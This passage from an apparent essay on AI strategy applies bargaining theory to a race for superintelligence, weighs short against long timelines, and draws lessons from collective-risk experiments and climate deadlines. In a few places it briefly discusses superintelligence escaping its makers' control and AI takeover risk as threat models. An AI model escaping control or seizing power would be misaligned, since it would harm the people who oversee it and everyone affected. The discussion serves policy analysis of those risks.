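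*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's work to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war. The situation closely resembles Fearon's if superintelligence would give its owner a large and lasting advantage. The longer a state expects a rival's advantage to last, the stronger its motive to prevent it. If the second period in the two-period example lasted ten times as long as the first, the prize would be worth 10 in that period. War now would then be worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.1 = 8.7 to the declining state, and peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9.

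Powell's emphasis on rapid shifts in power gives a reason to pace AI development that is separate from alignment. If AI changes the balance of power over years rather than months, a rival has time to find allies or negotiate, and less reason to attack.

AI also resembles the Iraqi case because outsiders can see little of it. German generals could count Russian regiments and follow the building of railways, and Japanese admirals knew how much oil they had. A government would have no such easy way to measure how close its rival is to superintelligence. The rival may also exaggerate its progress to attract investors or hide it to avoid an attack. Inspectors would help for the same reason they helped in Iraq, but only if governments were prepared to wait for their findings.

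Nuclear weapons are the largest difference between today and 1914 or 1941. A state that attacked a nuclear power could not expect anything like an 80 percent chance of winning at a cost of 0.1. Even if only the cost changed, rising to 1, fighting would be worth just 0.6 in the two-period example, less than even a poor peace. Nuclear weapons therefore make a full-scale attack much less attractive, unless the attacker thinks superintelligence will soon make its own arsenal useless. They do less to discourage sabotage, which does the attacker little harm as long as the victim does not retaliate.

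The fear of losing control of AI has no counterpart in these wars. A larger Russian army would have obeyed the tsar, so Russia stood to gain from the shift that Germany feared. If superintelligence might escape its makers, the country that builds it could lose as much as its rivals. If the rising state thought it had a 50% chance of losing everything to its own system, the 0.8 it expected to keep in the second period would be worth only 0.4, and it would give up much less by accepting a bargain that limited the system. Governments that take this danger seriously should find agreement easier than Germany and Russia did, although each would still have to check that the other was complying.

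A country ahead in AI may also be able to offer its rival something more useful than promises of good behaviour. It could let inspectors count its most powerful chips, or agree to keep its stock of them below a limit, while the rival was still strong enough to object. This resembles the rising state limiting its own growth in Fearon's model, and the rival could check it before the balance of power shifted. But the limit would have to tighten as training became more efficient.

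## Do deadlines improve priorities and cooperation?

Fear that they would soon lose their chance to act helped push Germany and Japan into war, but people also use deadlines to decide what to do first and to get everyone to do their share. Someone who has two years to influence AI should drop plans that take ten, and rivals who see the same danger ahead might agree to stop before they reach it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives examples of plans that need many years to have an effect. If AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, campaigners gain little by recruiting school pupils today, or by backing candidates for state office who might reach national office years later. Both plans look much better if automation comes in 2035. People who never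 ask about timing can spend years on such work without noticing that it depends on automation coming late.

### Weighing a short window against a long one

People seldom know how long their window for action is, so they have to compare what their work would achieve in a short window and in a long one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the window is short, and an hour of work would do five times as much good in a short window as in a long one. The short window then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected value of that hour, and the long window contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The short window accounts for about 56 percent of the value, even though the long one is four times as likely.

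If *p* is the chance of a short window and *k* is how many times more the work counts there, the short case's share of the value is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With a 5 percent chance and the same multiplier, the share is 0.25 / 1.20, or about 21 percent. If one plan works only in a short window and an equally good one works only in a long window, the first is the better choice when *p* is more than 1/(*k* + 1), which is one in six when *k* is 5.

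The multiplier matters as much as the probability, and it is harder to estimate. If work counts only twice as much in a short window, a 20 percent chance of a short window gives that case a third of the expected value. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists several reasons the multiplier might be high. Fewer people will have had time to start working on the problem, so each of them matters more. They can also predict more about AI built soon than about AI built in 20 years. And if the window turns out to be long, people who planned for a short one will usually have time to change their plans.

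Forethought replies that a long window gives money and expertise time to grow. It estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, the movement's resources would grow two- to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. The upper end of that range would cancel out a fivefold advantage for work in the short window. But governments and other donors would probably spend more by then too, so each person's contribution would matter less.

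Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if full automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and officials can achieve this larger reduction if automation comes early, so it advises them to focus on that possibility. It advises funders to look further ahead, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a hurry.

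The multiplier also depends on the action. If a law would take longer to pass than the short window lasts, its multiplier is zero, no matter how few people are working on it.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that some kinds of work are less valuable when people do them too soon, because people see distant problems poorly, much as a nearsighted person sees distant objects. A researcher might spend ten years on a safety technique and then discover that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that AI companies would have developed the technique anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

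Other work is worth more if it starts early, because its benefits accumulate. Ord's examples are choosing a better direction, learning skills and recruiting people. An hour spent on recruitment might eventually lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, since he did not know how many years such research would need.

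When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he expected most of the danger to be 25 to 35 years away. If only a year is left, the same reasoning leads to nearly opposite advice, because new recruits would finish training too late and researchers can already study systems much like the ones they need to make safe. A deadline can therefore change which work comes first, even for people who would have worked equally hard without it.

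*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that slow research can still be worthwhile when time is short, because capable AI could continue a programme that researchers leave unfinished. Without that programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. This approach would work only if the AI were trustworthy enough to do safety research and people still had time to check its results.

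### Betting everything on the short case

In the example with a 20 percent chance of a short window, the chance of a long one is 80 percent. If everyone working on AI safety stopped training newcomers and building relationships with Chinese officials in 2026, they might reach 2036 with few successors and nobody to negotiate with. Delaney concedes that people can't rush this kind of work at the end, so switching from short plans to long ones has a downside.

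In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning a portfolio of work because there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world. One person can still specialise in short timelines if others cover long ones. Delaney suggests that staff at AI companies and senior officials should concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on long ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. For the group as a whole, he would plan for somewhat earlier dates than the median.

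Some plans are useful in both cases. In the example, a plan that works two thirds as well in each case as the plan specialised for it has an expected value of 1.2, compared with 1 or 0.8 for the specialised plans. Teaching more people to test AI systems may be such a plan.

A subtler mistake is to add one helpful assumption after another. Card players who can win only by drawing an ace should play as if the ace is coming, which they call playing to their outs. People who are pessimistic about AI sometimes reason the same way. They might assume that the window is short because work matters most in that case, then that a government will listen, then that a particular safety technique will work. If each assumption has an independent 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 percent. To match the expected value of a plan that helps in every case, a plan that helps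 only in that one would have to achieve 125 times as much there.

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption tend to allow themselves more, and end up planning for circumstances that don't match reality. The reasoning can also favour long windows. Delaney points out that someone who expects a short window to end in disaster whatever people do may put all their effort into the long one.

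### Groups that can see the danger

A shared deadline might also help people who don't trust each other to cooperate. Economists and biologists have tested this with games in which a group can lose money unless its members together pay enough to prevent a disaster. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes one such game, in which six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay in nothing, €2 or €4. If the group had not raised €120 by the end, every player risked losing whatever they had left.

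Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. At 10 percent, players had little reason to pay, since someone who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for someone who paid a fair share and helped the group succeed. At 90 percent, someone who paid nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group failed. Half the groups at that risk still failed, although they knew the target, the deadline and the odds.

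In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups who did not know how large a loss would be cooperated about as well as groups who did, but cooperation collapsed when groups did not know how much they had to pay to prevent the loss. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much of this second kind of uncertainty it takes for cooperation to collapse. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the exact number after they had decided how many chips to buy.

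| Threshold | What one more chip saves its buyer, on average, by lowering the risk | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

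An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by ten percentage points. This saves the buyer €1.50 on average, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, an extra chip saves its buyer only €0.75 on average, and each player does better by leaving it to someone else. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15 / 0.95), and behaviour in the experiment changed sharply between ranges of ten and 20.

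Even in the widest range, the group as a whole should still buy the chip, which costs €1 but saves the ten players €1.50 between them and pays them another €0.50. Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, when players know the threshold exactly and everyone else is doing their share, anyone who holds back causes the loss and suffers from it.

An uncertain threshold is still better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, found that groups bought 49 chips on average when there was no threshold for catastrophe, 77 when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. The uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, which would help reduce gradual damage, but 77 chips could not have prevented the catastrophe even if the threshold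 had been 100.

Those groups decided only once, whereas governments and companies can respond to what others do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round version of the game in which six players each started with $40. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240.

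Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups better information halfway through. Learning that the target was between $84 and $156 did not help, but a range of $108 to $132 raised the chance of success to 61 percent, although with ten groups in each version this could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups given the second range paid the $132 that guaranteed success. That would have cost each player $22, which is $2 more than a fair share of the $120 that most groups aimed for.

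Uncertainty about how much time is left may do less harm. When players know the target but not how many rounds they have, groups reach it about as often as when they know both, and players contribute earlier but less equally.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In AI, nobody knows how much time is left or which capabilities would put the systems beyond human control. A company considering a six-month delay can therefore reason that its own delay would hardly change the chance of disaster but would certainly lose it customers. In the experiments, most players facing a similar choice broke their pledges once the range was wide enough.

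This happens even though uncertainty can make the danger worse for everyone. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) shows that greater uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the last. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. Three degrees for certain does 9 units of damage, while equal chances of two and four degrees do 10 on average. More uncertainty then gives the world as a whole more reason to act, even though it can leave each country with less reason to act alone.

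In the games, generous players can make up for selfish ones by buying extra chips, but one careless AI developer might build an uncontrollable system whatever the others do. A company deciding whether to hold back therefore needs a way to check on its rivals more than it needs an exact date. Some developers may also expect to gain from crossing the threshold, whereas every player in the games knew they would lose money by crossing it.

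Both research teams conclude that countries should add penalties when they can't rely on fear of the threshold. The treaty that protects the ozone layer restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gives even a government that cares little about ozone a reason to join. In AI, governments could agree to limit the computing power developers use in training and refuse to sell chips to anyone who exceeds the limit. They might set the limit in the wrong place, but everyone would know where it was and what the penalty was for exceeding it.

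Campaigners cannot count on getting the same effect by naming an exact date for the loss of control. The players had good reason to believe the number 150, because the experimenters had set it and would pay them accordingly. Governments have advisers who know that the forecasts disagree, so announcing a date does not narrow the range they are considering.

### How people think when time is short

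Even a correct deadline can make people choose badly. In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee offered people a choice between two similar tasks with different rewards. More people chose the task with the smaller reward when it was available for only a short time, although they had plenty of time to finish either. In one experiment, the share who chose the smaller reward rose from about one in eight to almost one in three. The effect was stronger among people who felt busy, and weaker when the researchers drew attention to the rewards as people chose.

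The rewards in these experiments were small, so the results don't show that a minister would make the same mistake about AI. But officials have many chances to make it in their ordinary work. An official might spend the week responding to a company's latest model because journalists want a comment by Friday, and put off training inspectors because that has no deadline.

Organisations may also become less flexible under pressure. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threatened organisations consider less information, leave more decisions to senior leaders, and fall back on what they already know how to do. They called this threat rigidity. It can help in a familiar emergency, such as a fire the staff have trained for, but it is dangerous when the problem is new.

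Later research found that a threat can make organisations more willing to spend but less willing to change. Clark Gilbert (2005) studied how American newspapers responded to the internet. Managers who saw it as a threat found money for websites but used them mostly to reproduce the printed paper. A defence ministry that hears it has one year to deal with superintelligence might find the money at once and spend it on an arms race, because arms races are the kind of problem it knows.

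Research on scarcity suggests that people who are short of time borrow too much from the future. Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir (2012) gave some quiz players very few seconds per round. Some could borrow seconds from later rounds, but they lost more time later than they gained. Hurried players who could borrow did so so heavily that they scored worse than equally hurried players who could not. An AI company does something similar when it skips safety tests to meet a release date and has to repair the system later.

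Other findings about scarcity are less reliable. In 2018 a large replication project could not reproduce another result from the same paper, that scarcity tires people mentally. When Shah and his colleagues repeated their own experiments, they reproduced the borrowing result but not the one on fatigue. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published a wider project that repeated 20 studies of scarcity, with some clear successes and some clear failures. The borrowing result is therefore better supported than the popular claim that scarcity makes people less intelligent.

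The evidence on frightening messages is more encouraging for people who want to raise the alarm. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants, that compared such messages with milder ones or none. The frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58 percent of the time. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

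The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and larger for actions people need to take only once. Some psychologists think these findings still overstate the effect of fear. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok analysed a smaller set of more tightly controlled studies and concluded that a threat changes behaviour only when people feel able to respond to it.

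Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking, but nobody can avoid an AI takeover by changing their own habits. A warning about AI is therefore more likely to work if it comes with a request the listener can act on, such as supporting a particular bill. The studies also provide little evidence about what happens when people hear the same alarm for years.

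### How a target for 2030 became twelve years to live

Climate campaigners have already tried deadlines on the public. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global net carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 percent below their 2010 level by 2030, and to zero by around 2050. *The Guardian* told its readers that there were 12 years left to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, though she later said that only her opponents would take this literally.

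The year 2030 was a milestone towards a temperature target governments had chosen. If they miss the target, every further cut in emissions will still reduce the damage, and 1.6 °C of warming will be better than 1.7 °C. Researchers sometimes describe the target as a cliff too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a paper about a cooperation game, calls 1.5 °C a threshold beyond which the effects could quickly worsen. Hurlstone and colleagues write that scientists agree that dangerous climate thresholds exist, but not that one lies at 2 °C, the older international target.

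Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something terrible would happen to the whole world in 2030. That year Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that the deadline gave a false impression of precision. They feared that as it approached, people would despair or stop believing the warnings, and that governments might use the emergency to justify risky measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline.

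Robert Kopp and colleagues made a related criticism of the phrase "tipping point" in 2024. They argued that people use it for very different processes, from ice sheets that would take centuries to melt to sudden changes in society, and that there is little evidence that the phrase makes anyone act. They also warned that it might distract people from damage already happening. Scientists who study tipping points, such as Timothy Lenton, reply that parts of the climate can change abruptly and irreversibly, and that leaving this out would understate the danger. Both sides want faster cuts in emissions, so their dispute is mostly about how to describe the risk.

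Defenders of the 2030 deadline say it made a distant problem feel personal. In September 2019 several million people joined a week of climate protests, many of them schoolchildren who would still be young in 2030. But Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in August 2018, before the IPCC report came out, so the deadline did not start the movement. It probably helped the movement grow, but so did Thunberg's fame and two hot summers in Europe, and nobody can separate their effects.

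The report's 2050 date had a clearer effect on law than the warning that the world had 12 years left. In 2019 Britain's official climate advisers drew on the report when they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament adopted that target within two months. Ministers could work backwards from 2050 to decide when to end sales of petrol cars or replace gas boilers, but they could not plan such steps from the 12-year warning.

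### After the date has passed

In March 2009 Prince Charles said that the world had less than 100 months to avoid the risk of catastrophic climate change. That period ended in the summer of 2017, and in July 2019 he said that the next 18 months would be decisive. Opponents of climate policy collect and mock statements like these to argue that the warnings are worthless. Nobody has measured well how much the missed dates have reduced trust.

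A warning can be right even if its date passes without disaster. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, the United Nations' former climate chief, and several colleagues wrote that emissions had to start falling by 2020 for the world to meet its temperature goals. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic but soon rose again, and 2024 was the first calendar year in which the world was more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The evidence since 2017 largely supports the warning, but people who mistook the deadline for action for a prediction of disaster in 2020 would still think Figueres had been wrong.

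A missed deadline can also make people stop trying. In a game with a known threshold, a group that can no longer raise enough money gains nothing by paying more, so giving up is rational. People who think of 1.5 °C as a cliff may wrongly draw the same conclusion about the climate once warming passes it. Campaigners who say that 2027 is the last chance to control AI will likewise find it hard to explain in 2028 why anyone should still support a treaty or pay for safety research, even if both could still reduce the danger.

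Some groups do keep going after a bad start. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that when a group had fallen behind, cooperative players persisted longer if they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication made no difference to players determined to pay nothing.

Intermediate deadlines can also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Milinski and others required groups to reach a first target halfway through the game. Payments rose towards the middle, dropped sharply after the first deadline, and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target than groups without a halfway target. For AI, governments could set dates for tasks that anyone can verify are complete, such as a first inspection of every large data centre. If they missed a date, they would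 know how far behind they were while they could still reach the final goal.
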